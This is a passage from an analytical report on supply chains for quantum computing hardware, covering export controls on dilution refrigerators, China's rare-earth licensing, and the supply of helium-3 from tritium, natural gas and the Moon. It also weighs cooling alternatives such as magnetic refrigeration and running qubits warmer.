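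| 2023 | QuantumCTek begins deliveries; Hefei Zhileng founded | Spain controls large refrigerators (May) |
| 2024 | Origin Quantum and Hefei Zhileng bring out new models (June) | BIS lists 22 quantum organizations (May); US list takes effect (September) |

Chinese firms were already delivering refrigerators before the September 2024 list, so the list cannot have prompted their development. The May 2024 listings cannot explain models that appeared only a month later. Cold Facts' *Refrigeration Breakthrough Takes Chinese Quantum Science Near Absolute Zero* (2021) shows that the Institute of Physics had a working dry refrigerator before the first quantum listings. CASQI, the maker with the best published results, came out of the same institute.

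A Western refrigerator as powerful as the EZ-Q falls below the allied threshold of 600 microwatts, so even after September 2024 a Chinese buyer that was not on the Entity List could generally import one without a license. The allied controls therefore protect Chinese makers mainly in the market for larger machines, such as the SL1000. PostQuantum raises the possibility that QuantumCTek chose 450 microwatts to stay under the limit. That seems unlikely, because the limit does not apply to Chinese machines sold inside China.

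Controls on named buyers are a better candidate, since QuantumCTek's first deliveries came about 18 months after BIS listed it. But the project leader, Wang Zhehui, spoke of years of research, which suggests the work began before the listing. Wang also told Global Times that all the refrigerators for the Zuchongzhi computer were still Finnish. The Hefei laboratory had been on the Entity List for more than two years by then, and the listing had not forced this project, China's most prominent, to switch suppliers.

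Defenders of the backfire claim can answer that the threat of controls matters as much as the controls. According to PostQuantum, Reuters carried talk of refrigerators as a "good chokepoint" in 2019, after the 2018 notice. A Chinese planner therefore had reason to fund a local supplier before any government refused a license. This is plausible, and it would make American policy partly responsible for work that started in 2018 or later. But China already wanted to replace foreign technology in many fields. When Asia Times reported on Hefei Zhileng's project, apparently in 2023, the people behind it promised to end refrigerator imports, and a group owned by the city of Hefei was providing seed money. They might have made the same promise without any American threat.

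Sales growth is also inconclusive. Liangyi's revenue rose 177 percent in 2024, and QuantumCTek's quantum computing revenue rose 112 percent in 2025, the first full year under the list. Both figures fit Huber's account of laboratories turning to local suppliers. But some of QuantumCTek's growth came from China Telecom's own quantum company, a customer that had just become its largest shareholder.

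A fair test of whether the controls backfired would need to estimate what China would have built without them. The most useful data would be the number of refrigerators Chinese laboratories bought each year since about 2018, by maker. If the Chinese makers' share jumped after each restriction, especially among listed buyers, that would support the claim that the controls backfired. A steady rise would count against it. Researchers would also need a comparison with an input that the West did not restrict in the same way. Lasers are the closest one. The Chinese laser maker PreciLasers won about 9 percent of the world market without any export control aimed at quantum lasers, which suggests China would eventually have made its own refrigerators too.

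On this evidence, the controls probably did more to increase sales of Chinese refrigerators than to spur their invention. Whether they backfired depends on how far they brought forward a competitive Chinese industry and how long they delayed Chinese laboratories, and nobody has measured either. If they brought the industry forward by five years and delayed the laboratories by six months, they backfired. If the figures are closer to one year for the industry and two for the laboratories, the controls did roughly what their supporters wanted.

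### What the controls still cost China

Any delay from the controls is hard to see in the work of the best laboratories. According to 国盾量子, in 2025 the University of Science and Technology of China's Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor passed the point at which adding qubits to an error-correcting code reduces errors. Google had reported the same step in December 2024. PostQuantum does not accept that the Chinese result matches Google's. Even a one-year gap could have many causes besides refrigerators, and the university had Finnish refrigerators.

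The controls probably do more harm to smaller groups and to anyone who wants to build many machines. A university that would once have ordered a Bluefors refrigerator now has to consider whether a seller with two years of experience can keep its own model running. Time lost to breakdowns is spread over many groups and doesn't appear in announcements of new records.

Chinese refrigerator makers may also depend on foreign pulse-tube coolers, though sources disagree about how much. PostQuantum says that coolers from Lihan, the main Chinese supplier, do not perform well enough below 4 kelvin for a dilution refrigerator, while Vidal Bustamante and Burke list Lihan among the four companies that make suitable coolers. If PostQuantum is right, the United States and Japan could slow all ten Chinese refrigerator makers by jointly restricting cooler exports.

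Such a cutoff might not work for long. CSSC Pengli builds about 1,000 Gifford-McMahon coolers a year, mostly for uses such as MRI scanners. These work on nearly the same gas cycle as pulse-tube coolers, but vibrate more because they have a moving part at the cold end. The company therefore knows much of what it needs to make pulse-tube coolers. A refrigerator builder can also use several weaker coolers in place of a strong one.

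Claims that Chinese quantum computers are mostly domestic can hide these gaps. Origin Quantum says 80 percent of its Wukong computer is domestic, including the refrigerator. PostQuantum thinks the other 20 percent probably includes the pulse-tube coolers, helium-3 and parametric amplifiers. A percentage based on the number or cost of parts is a poor guide to whether the machine could run without the foreign ones.

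### Sales that Western makers lost

In the clearest case of a lost sale, Britain stopped Oxford Instruments from filling an order from the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences. Bluefors reportedly got the business instead, so no Chinese maker gained from the refusal.

Refusals like this could easily have hurt Oxford's refrigerator division, which made only about £1 million in its last full year before the sale to Quantum Design. At the average price estimated above, ten lost machines would have been worth £4 million to £6 million. The division's overall figures do not show how much of its trouble came from China, and weak margins elsewhere could have caused the same trouble.

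Bluefors had more to lose because of its size. According to PostQuantum, Scikro, one of the distributors that BIS listed in March 2025, sold imported Bluefors machines before it switched to Chinese ones. This is a small but direct sign that a Western maker lost a sales channel to local competitors.

Western makers may later lose more sales in other countries. Huber expects fierce competition at home to push Chinese suppliers abroad, although they have filed few international patents so far. Wang said QuantumCTek wanted its refrigerators to "go global." A university in a country without a refrigerator maker might accept a less proven machine at a lower price, especially if a Western one needs an export license. China also requires licenses to export some cryogenic components, which could slow these sales.

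### Where the helium-3 comes from

China may find helium-3 harder to replace than the refrigerators that use it. According to PostQuantum, China produces almost none. But PostQuantum's helium-3 figures may be unreliable, because it also puts world production at under 200 liters a year. Bluefors alone makes about 250 refrigerators a year, which would need 2,500 liters at the minimum of 10 liters each.

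Chinese firms rarely name their helium-3 suppliers. The two main producers are the United States and Russia. Russia is the most likely source, because the United States controls exports of the gas and has put many of China's leading quantum laboratories on its Entity List. This is an inference, since neither Russia nor China publishes figures for the trade.

China presumably has some helium-3 of its own, because its nuclear weapons program needs tritium. Its two Canadian-designed heavy-water reactors at Qinshan also produce tritium as a by-product. A kilogram of tritium yields about 400 liters of helium-3 in its first year, enough to fill 4 to 40 refrigerators. If Hefei Zhileng really built 60 machines a year, it would need 600 to 6,000 liters, the first-year yield of 1.5 to 15 kilograms of tritium. A weapons stockpile of a few kilograms could therefore support a research program with small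 refrigerators, but probably not several factories making large ones. The gas would also have to be extracted and purified, and the military would have to agree to release it.

Cooling methods that avoid helium-3 do not yet get cold enough for superconducting qubits. Refindustry's *China advances helium-3-free cooling to 106 millikelvin* (2026) reports that researchers in Hefei, Beijing and Shanghai set a record for one kind of magnetic cooling. At 106 millikelvin, heat alone would put a 5-gigahertz qubit in the wrong state about 9 percent of the time. Until such methods get much colder, new Chinese refrigerators will need helium-3 that is either imported or produced from the country's own tritium.

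## Quantum inputs that come from China and Russia

Western makers of refrigerators and lasers depend on materials from China and Russia, much as Chinese refrigerator makers depend on foreign helium-3. The quantities are small, and a quantum company may never handle the materials directly because they arrive inside a cooler or laser from a supplier elsewhere. Most of the examples below come from Vidal Bustamante and Burke, who drew on interviews and published literature.

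| Input | Use | Main source | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmium | Heat storage in pulse-tube coolers | China and Russia (mining) | Toshiba in Japan makes the finished alloy |
| Gadolinium | Heat storage in the same coolers | China | Konoshima in Japan makes the finished compounds |
| Erbium, ytterbium, neodymium | Amplifying laser light | China (refining) | Few for erbium and ytterbium |
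| Terbium | Crystals in optical isolators | China (refining) | Teledyne FLIR and Coherent in the United States make some crystals |
| Thin-film lithium niobate | Switching and converting light on chips | China | Sumitomo Metal Mining and NTT in Japan |
| Silicon-28 | Material around silicon-spin qubits | Russia | South Africa |
| Rubidium-87 | Qubits, atomic clocks and sensors | Russia | No American enrichment |

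### Lasers and optical chips

Erbium, ytterbium and neodymium amplify light in many lasers. A pump laser raises their atoms, embedded in a glass fiber or crystal, to a higher energy state. Light from a seed laser then triggers the atoms to release that energy as more light of the same color. Ytterbium suits the 1,013-nanometer light used in a rubidium machine, and erbium suits the 1,560-nanometer light that suppliers convert to 780 nanometers. New American refining capacity, due to open by 2027, will not cover either element.

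The isolator that protects a laser from its own reflections usually contains a terbium crystal inside a strong magnet. The crystal turns the light's polarization by an angle

θ = VBL

where B is the magnetic field, L is the crystal's length and V measures how strongly the material responds. For terbium gallium garnet, V is about 40 radians per tesla per meter at 1,064 nanometers, so a 1-tesla magnet and a 2-centimeter crystal turn the light by 45 degrees. Reflected light turns another 45 degrees in the same sense on its way back, and a polarizer then blocks it. Vidal Bustamante and Burke estimate that the United States could set up its own production of these crystals for less than $5 million. The new plant would still need terbium oxide, which comes mostly from China.

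Lithium niobate would cost far more to replace. Its refractive index changes with an electric field, so a chip can use it to switch light quickly, and it can also convert light from one color to another. American companies grow the bulk crystal, but none makes the very thin, flat films on wafers at commercial scale. Vidal Bustamante and Burke estimate that creating that capacity would cost $100 million to $300 million. A company executive told them in January 2026 about recent restrictions on American customers, but the two researchers don't say whether the Chinese government or the sellers imposed them. Two Japanese companies also make thin-film wafers, so a refused customer can buy from them, but may have to adjust its manufacturing process to the new wafers.

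### Isotopes by the kilogram

The United States uses less than a kilogram of refined rubidium-87 and roughly 10 kilograms of silicon-28 a year. Several years' supply would fit in a cupboard, so most of the cost of a government reserve would be the isotopes themselves.

Silicon-spin qubits need isotopically pure material more than neutral-atom machines do. About 28 percent of natural rubidium is rubidium-87, and the cooling lasers in a neutral-atom machine act only on that isotope. A laboratory can load its traps from ordinary rubidium and pump away the rest, although purified material leaves less stray gas. Compact clocks and sensors that hold the vapor in a sealed cell need the pure isotope more. Silicon-spin qubits have no such workaround, because the unwanted silicon-29 is in the crystal beside the electron. But a 100-nanometer layer on a 300-millimeter wafer contains only about 16 milligrams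 of silicon, so a kilogram could in principle cover some 60,000 wafers, though fewer in practice because deposition wastes much of the gas. ASP Isotopes, which enriches silicon in South Africa, announced commercial production in March 2025, which gives Western buyers an alternative to Russia.

### How holmium copper stores heat

Pulse-tube coolers need holmium for the regenerator, the filling that holds the helium's heat between pulses. Most solids store heat as vibrations of their atoms, and at very low temperatures this capacity falls with the cube of the temperature. At 4 kelvin, a cubic centimeter of lead, the traditional filling, stores less than 0.01 joules for each kelvin it warms, while the same volume of compressed helium carries several tenths of a joule. The lead would warm up almost at once, and most of the gas would reach the cold end too warm to cool anything.

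Holmium copper (HoCu₂) stores heat magnetically. Each holmium atom behaves like a tiny magnet, and below about 10 kelvin these magnets settle into a regular pattern. Heat from the incoming gas disturbs the pattern without warming the material much. After the gas has expanded and cooled the plate, it flows back through the regenerator, and the magnets return to their pattern and release the heat into the gas. The effect is strongest between about 7 and 10 kelvin, but at 4 kelvin the alloy still stores more than ten times as much heat as lead. Makers often put gadolinium oxysulfide at the coldest end because its magnetic change happens near 5 kelvin. Erbium-nickel alloys can do a similar job, but erbium also comes mainly from China.

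Holmium copper is about 56 percent holmium by weight. Cooler makers buy the alloy from Toshiba, build it into their coolers, and sell those to refrigerator companies. A Finnish refrigerator with an American cooler can therefore depend on Chinese ore and a Japanese factory. A dispute between China and Japan could disrupt American cooler production even if relations between Washington and Beijing were calm. China reportedly held back rare-earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010. Existing coolers would keep running, because the alloy stays inside them.

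### What the 2025 controls did to supply

On October 9, 2025, China announced that exports of holmium, erbium, ytterbium and two other rare earths would require a license. It suspended the requirement on November 7, one day before it was due to start (Chen and Woo, Reuters, 2025). Exporters therefore never needed a license for holmium, and any effect on supply came from the threat of the requirement.

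The effect on price is harder to judge. Holmium trades in small amounts, and Vidal Bustamante and Burke quote a price for helium-3 but not for holmium or its alloy. A month's warning probably led some buyers to order early, which would have pushed the price up temporarily. Cooler makers could probably have absorbed an increase, since the alloy is one part of a machine that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

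The controls of April 2025 matter more in practice. They require case-by-case licenses for seven other elements, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes them as still in force. The seven include gadolinium, which is used in the coldest part of the cooler, and terbium, which is used in the isolator. Gadolinium is therefore the only rare earth in a cooler that now needs a Chinese license, although discussions of quantum supply chains usually mention holmium.

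### China's controls in December 2026

Most of the Chinese controls that affect quantum hardware apply to materials with much larger uses elsewhere.

| Control | Relevance to quantum hardware | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium and germanium (2023) | Laser chips; germanium-spin qubits | In force |
| Near-total ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States (December 2024) | The same materials | Suspended to January 27, 2027 |
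| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | Potentially any controlled input | In force |
| Licenses for molybdenum, indium and three other metals (February 2025) | Superconducting circuits and their connections | Apparently in force |
| Licenses for seven rare earths (April 2025) | Terbium crystals; gadolinium in coolers | In force |
| Licenses for five more rare earths (October 2025) | Holmium in coolers; erbium and ytterbium in lasers | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |
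| Licenses for some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths (October 2025) | Mainly magnets | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |
| Licenses for quantum cryptography and some cryogenic components | Complete devices and parts | Apparently in force |

China has suspended its ban on gallium and germanium exports, but exporters still need a license for each shipment. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese officials can therefore delay or refuse a shipment without announcing a new policy. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on sales to American military users remains. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is funding 18 quantum companies to test whether their designs can reach a useful scale. A Chinese official might count these companies as military users, although China has not said publicly how it would treat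 them.

China's October 2025 rule on foreign-made goods resembled the American content rule, which normally starts at 25 percent of a product's value. The Chinese threshold was 0.1 percent, according to CSET's English translation, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). A manufacturer would have had trouble proving that its product was below that limit.

China's controls on quantum cryptography and cryogenic components affect Western quantum computing less, because Western companies also make these products.

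### The Affiliates Rule and the truce

With the Affiliates Rule of September 30, 2025, BIS tried to close the gap around subsidiaries of listed companies. Any company at least half owned by listed organizations, directly or through other companies, would face the same license requirements as its owners. BIS would add listed owners' stakes together, so the rule would cover a firm in which two listed institutes held 30 and 25 percent.

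The rule would extend license requirements from a listed company to its subsidiaries, but not to its owners. It would automatically cover the subsidiaries of QuantumCTek, which is on the list, but not China Telecom, which controls QuantumCTek. It would also miss spin-offs in which a listed university holds a fifth of the shares, and so would leave out many young quantum companies.

The rule applied for about six weeks. China announced its October controls nine days after BIS published the rule, and President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October. According to the White House account in Fortune (2025), China agreed to pause its rare-earth controls in exchange for the United States rolling back its expanded curbs on Chinese companies. Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls*, a law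 firm's summary, describes the same exchange. China kept its earlier licensing rules from April, and the United States kept the Entity List and its existing controls on quantum items.

Both suspensions have since been extended to January 10, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its suspension in November 2026, when it was due to end on November 9. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the same new date for China's October controls. Both suspensions only pause existing rules, so the controls will return automatically unless the two governments act again. BIS has also said it will consider public comments on the Affiliates Rule in later rulemaking, so a permanent version might differ from the first.

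In the bargain, the United States left open a gap in its quantum export controls that it had already identified, because China could withhold materials that American car and weapons makers needed. Quantum companies had little part in that decision. The United States also had leverage, since China gave up its broadest controls while facing new tariffs. The deal covered several disputes at once, so the matching dates don't prove that rare earths alone stopped the Affiliates Rule.

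China's licensing system is the more lasting source of pressure. In May 2026 the White House said China had agreed to address American concerns about rare-earth shortages. Henry Sanderson, an associate fellow at RUSI, told S&P Global (2026) that the wording suggested China would keep requiring licenses. Sanderson also noted that neodymium was not among the elements China restricted in April 2025, so American laser makers that use it face less risk than those that need terbium.

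### Two attempts to rank the risks

Researchers at the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics mapped 160 companies and materials as a network with four tiers, from firms that build quantum processors down to suppliers of raw materials. They linked each company or material to its suppliers and buyers. They used customs codes to connect firms to trade data and simulated how a shock at one supplier would spread, allowing for inventories. They then removed companies and materials from the network, at random or starting with the best-connected, and measured the largest group that remained linked.

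The researchers conclude that the network withstands random failures but collapses after losing about 25 well-connected nodes, but their results support a weaker conclusion. The largest connected group held only about half of the network before any nodes were removed, which suggests that the map lacks many links. Random and targeted removals gave similar results until about the 24th node, when the largest group held about 37 percent of the network. Removing one more well-connected node cut that to about 24 percent. The drop may be due to one important connecting firm or to a link missing from the data. Twenty-five nodes are also nearly a sixth of the network, far more than any single export control would remove.

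The number of connections is also a poor measure of how easily a buyer can replace a supplier. A distributor of common vacuum parts may have dozens of customers who could switch within a week, while Toshiba may sell holmium copper to only a few cooler makers. The study's figure of 77 percent for China's share of rare-earth refining dates from 2020, and Global Rift now puts the share above 90 percent.

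*Strategic governance of quantum supply chains* (Cho, Kop and Lee, 2026) presents a Quantum Criticality Index that rates inputs on supply risk, substitutability and strategic significance. The indicators include how few countries produce an input, whether it is a by-product, and how likely governments are to restrict it. A neural network trained on demand, technology and policy data is meant to warn when an input is becoming more critical and to test scenarios such as a sudden export ban. Cho, Kop and Lee argue that official lists of critical minerals change too slowly and favor materials with large markets, so the lists can miss helium-3 and silicon-28.

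The neural network may perform worst on those inputs. It needs many past observations, but silicon-28 has a tiny market, few public prices and few past disruptions. Cho and colleagues chose molybdenum as their worked example. It is used in superconducting circuits and photon detectors, and China put it under license in February 2025. But molybdenum is also widely used in steel, and the United States mines more than it uses. Because it has good data, molybdenum is a convenient test of the method but a poor guide to how the index would perform on holmium.

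They also cite a NATO study that found more than 90 percent of high-purity processing for critical quantum components takes place outside the alliance. That figure doesn't measure dependence on rivals alone. Japan is outside NATO too, so Toshiba's holmium copper and Konoshima's gadolinium compounds would count toward it. An index that separated mining, refining and final processing by country would show that a buyer can rely on an ally for final processing and on China for mining.

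## New helium-3 and new cooling designs, 2022 to 2026

Official lists of critical materials can miss helium-3, as Cho, Kop and Lee warned. The US Energy Department added helium to its list in October 2026, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026). But it did so during a shortage of ordinary helium, which chipmakers and MRI scanners need. Helium-3 comes from different and far fewer sources.

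### Who supplies helium-3 now

Vidal Bustamante and Burke describe three sources, all based on the decay of tritium.

| Origin of the tritium | Seller | Liters per year |
|---|---|---|
| US weapons program | Energy Department, through Linde | 8,000 to 10,000 |
| Canadian power reactors | Laurentis Energy Partners, through Air Liquide | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Russian nuclear industry | Rosatom, the state nuclear company | Irregular exports since 2008 |

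Canada is the new source of helium-3. Air Liquide (2021) announced in December 2021 that it would purify and sell helium-3 from the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario, and sales began in 2022. Darlington's reactors use heavy water, in which tritium builds up. The station removes the tritium and stores it in sealed containers, where it slowly decays into helium-3. The helium-3 collects in the containers' empty space until Laurentis draws it off with a purpose-built tool, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

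Both ranges are uncertain. The American one matches GAO's figure from 2011, and Vidal Bustamante and Burke cite GAO for it, so it may be 15 years out of date. The DOE Isotope Program promises only "thousands of liters" a year. The Canadian range may include a backlog. A kilogram of tritium produces about 400 liters of helium-3 in its first year, so a steady 5,000 to 10,000 liters a year would require roughly 12 to 25 kilograms of tritium in storage. Darlington has one of the world's largest tritium reserves, but some of the early output was probably gas that had built up over many years, which Laurentis can sell only once. Croot and colleagues describe the Canadian gas as a temporary buffer.

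GII Research, which sells market reports, gives a much lower world total of 5,387 liters of helium-3 for 2024. That is hard to reconcile with refrigerator sales. Bluefors' output and market share imply that the world buys about 385 dilution refrigerators a year. Physics Today reports that one Oxford model needs about 15 liters, and Croot and colleagues estimate that a large dilution unit needs about 20. At those amounts, new refrigerators alone would take 5,800 to 7,700 liters a year. The market report may cover only part of the trade, or refrigerator makers may be using gas they bought earlier.

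Sources agree more closely on price. GII Research's average for 2024, $2,900 per liter, falls within Vidal Bustamante and Burke's range of $2,500 to $3,000. Physics Today reported about $2,400 in the years after the 2008 shortage, so the price has risen little since then, even before adjusting for inflation. Delivery takes 6 to 12 months, at least as long as the wait for a refrigerator. Bluefors (2026) advertises preconfigured systems that are ready to produce results in four months, so it presumably keeps gas in stock.

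### How much a large machine needs

Croot and colleagues report that IBM has shown a 1,000-qubit system with about 25 qubits per liter of helium-3, which means it uses about 40 liters, or two dilution units. The table applies this ratio to larger machines and compares the result with the 13,000 to 20,000 liters that the United States and Canada supply each year.

| Qubits | Helium-3 | Share of yearly supply | Cost at today's price |
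|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 liters | 0.2 to 0.3 percent | $100,000 to $120,000 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 liters | 20 to 31 percent | $10 million to $12 million |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 liters | Two to three years' worth | $100 million to $120 million |

Federal agencies also need helium-3 and expect to use just under 6,000 liters a year. If they are supplied first, 7,000 to 14,000 liters a year remain, and one machine with a million qubits would use three to six years of that supply. This is the amount for a single fill, since a refrigerator recirculates its helium-3. A company that spread the purchase over ten years would need 4,000 liters a year, which is large but not impossible.

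Vidal Bustamante and Burke's own estimate looks much smaller. They expect a large superconducting computer to need dozens of today's refrigerators, each holding tens of liters of helium-3. Fifty refrigerators with 40 liters each would hold 2,000 liters, a twentieth of the figure for a million qubits.

The gap comes from the number of qubits per refrigerator. Croot and colleagues assume about 1,000, so fifty refrigerators would hold 50,000 qubits, which is again 25 per liter. Fitting a million qubits into fifty refrigerators would put 20,000 in each. The coldest stage removes about 25 microwatts, so each qubit and its wiring could release only about 1 nanowatt there, but a single high-density control cable conducts about 11 nanowatts. "Dozens of refrigerators" is therefore reasonable for a machine with tens of thousands of qubits, or for one with a million if engineers redesign the wiring.

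The limited supply of helium-3 is a bigger obstacle than its price. At 25 qubits per liter, helium-3 costs $100 to $120 per qubit, while control electronics may cost about $5,000 per qubit even with custom boards. Builders could therefore pay several times today's price, which may make sources that once looked too expensive worthwhile. Making extra tritium just for its helium-3 would still be a poor choice, because tritium decays too slowly.

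### Old detectors and a federal reserve

The quickest new supply of helium-3 is already in neutron detectors at ports and border crossings. Vidal Bustamante and Burke estimate that helium-3 from retired detectors could meet projected US quantum demand for nearly a decade. That is plausible because the Department of Homeland Security's portal monitors held about 70,000 liters. This amount would provide 7,000 liters a year for ten years, or fill one million-qubit machine and most of a second at IBM's ratio of helium-3 to qubits.

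Some of this gas may already have other users, since the DOE Isotope Program lists recycling among the measures that reduced federal demand. The department would also have to buy replacement monitors before giving up the old ones. Recycling would be a one-time source, but it could cover the years it takes to develop other sources.

Vidal Bustamante and Burke also propose a helium-3 reserve for quantum computing within the Isotope Program, or at least a predictable yearly allocation. Quantum companies now compete for the gas with federal agencies and other commercial buyers. A reserve of 5,000 liters would fill 250 refrigerators at 20 liters each and cost $12.5 million to $15 million, which is inexpensive protection against a delivery failure. Filling the reserve from the existing supply would leave less for other users, so recycled detectors would be the better source.

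### Helium-3 from ordinary helium

Helium extracted from natural gas contains about 0.2 parts per million of helium-3, according to Physics Today, so one liter of helium-3 requires at least 5 million liters of ordinary helium. David O'Connor, a nuclear engineer at General Electric, estimated after the 2008 shortage that a "fair-sized" plant could produce 5,000 to 10,000 liters of helium-3 a year.

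Interlune, a Seattle company best known for its plans to mine the Moon, is starting on Earth by separating helium-3 from ordinary helium. Helium-3 boils at 3.2 kelvin and ordinary helium at 4.2, so helium-3 evaporates more readily and collects at the top of a cold column. In *The World Just Got a Little More Resilient*, co-founder Lai (2026) reported that the company had made 99 percent pure helium-3 in a column below 3 kelvin. The equipment would attach to plants that already liquefy helium, which would save much of the cooling cost.

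Interlune projects that this could triple US production of helium-3, according to GeekWire. That looks optimistic. If the US now produces 8,000 to 10,000 liters a year, tripling that would take another 16,000 to 20,000 liters. At a concentration of 0.2 parts per million, this would require extracting helium-3 from 80 to 100 million cubic meters of ordinary helium a year, even with perfect recovery, and the whole world produces somewhat less than 200 million. The projection would be more plausible if the wells had a richer mixture or if current US production were lower. All the helium the world produces in a year probably contains less than 40,000 liters of helium-3, about enough for one machine with a million qubits.

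That upper limit has also fallen for now. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that about 30 percent of world helium supply has been cut off since the war in Iran began. A helium-3 plant attached to a closed helium plant would produce nothing.

Even a few thousand liters a year would matter for export controls. Today a country needs a tritium stockpile to produce helium-3, which limits the main suppliers to three governments. Extraction from natural gas would open production to any country with a large helium plant and good low-temperature engineers, possibly including China. This would make the supply more secure for Western buyers but reduce their governments' leverage.

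### Helium-3 from the Moon

The solar wind has deposited helium-3 in the Moon's soil over billions of years. Bluefors has agreed to buy up to 10,000 liters of lunar helium-3 a year from Interlune, for delivery from 2028 to 2037. CIM Magazine, a Canadian mining publication, values the contract at more than $300 million. If Bluefors buys the full 100,000 liters, that is at least $3,000 per liter, about today's market price. Reim reports in *Interlune To Sell Thousands Of Liters Of Helium-3 From Moon* that Maybell ordered thousands of liters for yearly delivery from 2029.

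The US Energy Department placed a much smaller order. It agreed to buy three liters of lunar helium-3 by April 2029 at about the market price, according to space journalist Leonard David. That comes to less than $10,000, so the order is mostly a gesture of support.

Helium-3's low weight makes mining it on the Moon more plausible. Ten thousand liters weigh about 1.35 kilograms and sell for $25 million to $30 million. Collecting it is difficult because its expected concentration in lunar soil is so low (Timpe 2026, *Projected Environmental Impacts of Helium-3 Mining on the Lunar Surface*). At 10 parts per billion by weight, a fairly generous assumption, a year's delivery of 10,000 liters would take 135,000 tonnes of soil. Interlune has designed an excavator to process 100 tonnes an hour, so one machine could in principle dig that much in about eight weeks.

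Energy may be the larger problem. Heating all that soil by 700 degrees to release the gas would take about 3 megawatts year-round, unless the plant reused the heat or treated only the finest grains, which hold most of the gas. Interlune plans to remove the larger particles first. NASA has awarded the company a $6.9 million contract for an instrument that will heat lunar soil and measure the gases, planned for launch in 2028, according to Exterra JSC's *NASA Awards $6.9 Million Contract for First-Ever In-Situ Lunar Volatile Gas Measurements*. Interlune's chief scientist, Elizabeth Frank, said the data would help show how much power extraction needs.

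Interlune can't meet its delivery schedule with lunar gas alone. Deliveries to Bluefors begin in 2028, but Interlune planned its pilot plant on the Moon for 2029. GeekWire expects the first shipments to customers to use helium from Earth. The company's finances also look thin for lunar mining. Interlune (2026) reports nearly $500 million in binding purchase agreements, but only $23 million in venture capital and about $18 million from governments and other sources. It raised another $5 million in September, according to GeekWire's *Interlune raises $5M for initiatives that go beyond mining the moon* (2026). A quantum company planning for 2030 should probably not count on any lunar gas.

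### Plants instead of single refrigerators

Builders can also try to get more computing from each liter of helium-3. Croot and colleagues describe a typical large refrigerator as a module with two dilution units and two or three pulse-tube coolers. Its cooling power falls rapidly from stage to stage.

| Stage | Temperature | Approximate cooling power |
|---|---|---|
| First pulse-tube stage | 50 kelvin or below | 25 watts |
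| Second pulse-tube stage | 3.6 to 4.5 kelvin | 2 to 3 watts |
| Still | 1.2 kelvin or below | 4 to 5 milliwatts |
| Cold plate | 0.2 kelvin or below | 100 to 200 microwatts |
| Mixing chamber | 0.02 kelvin or below | 20 to 30 microwatts |

One plan is to join many refrigerator modules through cold tunnels, so that their processors can exchange signals without leaving the cold. Ideally, a technician could also warm and repair one module while the others kept running. A single giant refrigerator is limited by practical matters such as the size of a building's doors and the strength of its floor, and Croot and colleagues see no sign yet that larger refrigerators make cooling cheaper. They wrote in December 2025 that no manufacturer offered a modular system that customers could truly extend step by step. Bluefors now sells a Modular Cryogenic Platform alongside KIDE, its large refrigerator for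 more than 1,000 qubits.

Joining modules doesn't save helium-3, because each module still needs its own dilution units. The large Chinese refrigerator from CASQI doesn't save any either, since its four dilution units would hold about 80 liters if each holds 20.

Larger helium plants could save electricity and reduce the need for pulse-tube coolers. At 1,000 qubits per module, a million-qubit machine would need 2,000 to 3,000 pulse-tube coolers, each drawing 10 to 15 kilowatts, or 20 to 45 megawatts altogether. Bluefors has delivered about 15,000 cryocoolers in total. Croot and colleagues estimate that a pulse-tube cooler uses about 1,500 watts of electricity to remove one watt of heat near 4 kelvin, while a large liquid-helium plant uses about 220. Their figures for a pulse tube's power consumption and second-stage cooling imply that it uses more than 1,500 watts.

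Helium plants of this kind cool the gas with turbines, so they also avoid the holmium and gadolinium compounds in pulse-tube coolers. The photonic company PsiQuantum has ordered one from Linde Engineering for its Australian site. PsiQuantum needs no helium-3 because its detectors work at a few kelvin. In a superconducting machine, a central plant could replace the pulse tubes, but the last cooling step, to 20 millikelvin, would still require dilution units.

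### Cooling with magnets

A magnetic refrigerator uses a solid whose atoms behave like small magnets. A strong magnetic field lines them up, which releases heat, and a warmer stage carries that heat away. The machine then cuts the thermal link to that stage and lowers the field. As the atomic magnets fall out of line, they absorb heat from the solid and whatever is attached to it. Cooling stops when the field reaches zero, and the cycle must start again. A continuous version uses several of these solids so that at least one is cooling while others recharge.

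Croot and colleagues think continuous magnetic refrigeration could complement dilution refrigerators and reduce the demand for helium-3, but reaching a low enough temperature is difficult. In 2026 the Chinese team set a record for one helium-3-free material at 106 millikelvin, about five times the temperature of a superconducting qubit. The chance that heat disturbs a qubit depends on the ratio of its frequency to its temperature, so a qubit at 106 millikelvin would have to work at about 26 gigahertz for the same protection as a 5-gigahertz qubit at 20 millikelvin. Working at that frequency would require replacing nearly every amplifier, filter and circulator in present machines.

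Magnetic cooling could also create a new dependence on China. Several common magnetic coolants contain gadolinium, which already needs a Chinese export license, or ytterbium, which may need one from January 2027.

### Running the qubits warmer

Running a refrigerator at 30 millikelvin instead of 20 would save a lot of helium-3. Cooling power grows with the square of the temperature, so the refrigerator would remove 2.25 times as much heat. If heat limits the number of qubits, each liter of helium-3 could serve 56 qubits instead of 25, and a million qubits would need about 18,000 liters. The chance that heat puts a 5-gigahertz qubit in its upper state would rise from 6 in a million to about 3 in 10,000. That is small next to today's errors of a few in 1,000, but it would matter more as qubits improve. Croot and colleagues argue for staying at or below 20 millikelvin because large machines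 need uniformly low errors.

Silicon-spin qubits offer a bigger gain because laboratories have run some above 1 kelvin. In the module above, the still provides roughly 200 times as much cooling as the mixing chamber. Pumping on ordinary liquid helium reaches about 1 kelvin, so a machine that worked at that temperature would need no helium-3. But its qubits would have to match the accuracy of colder ones.

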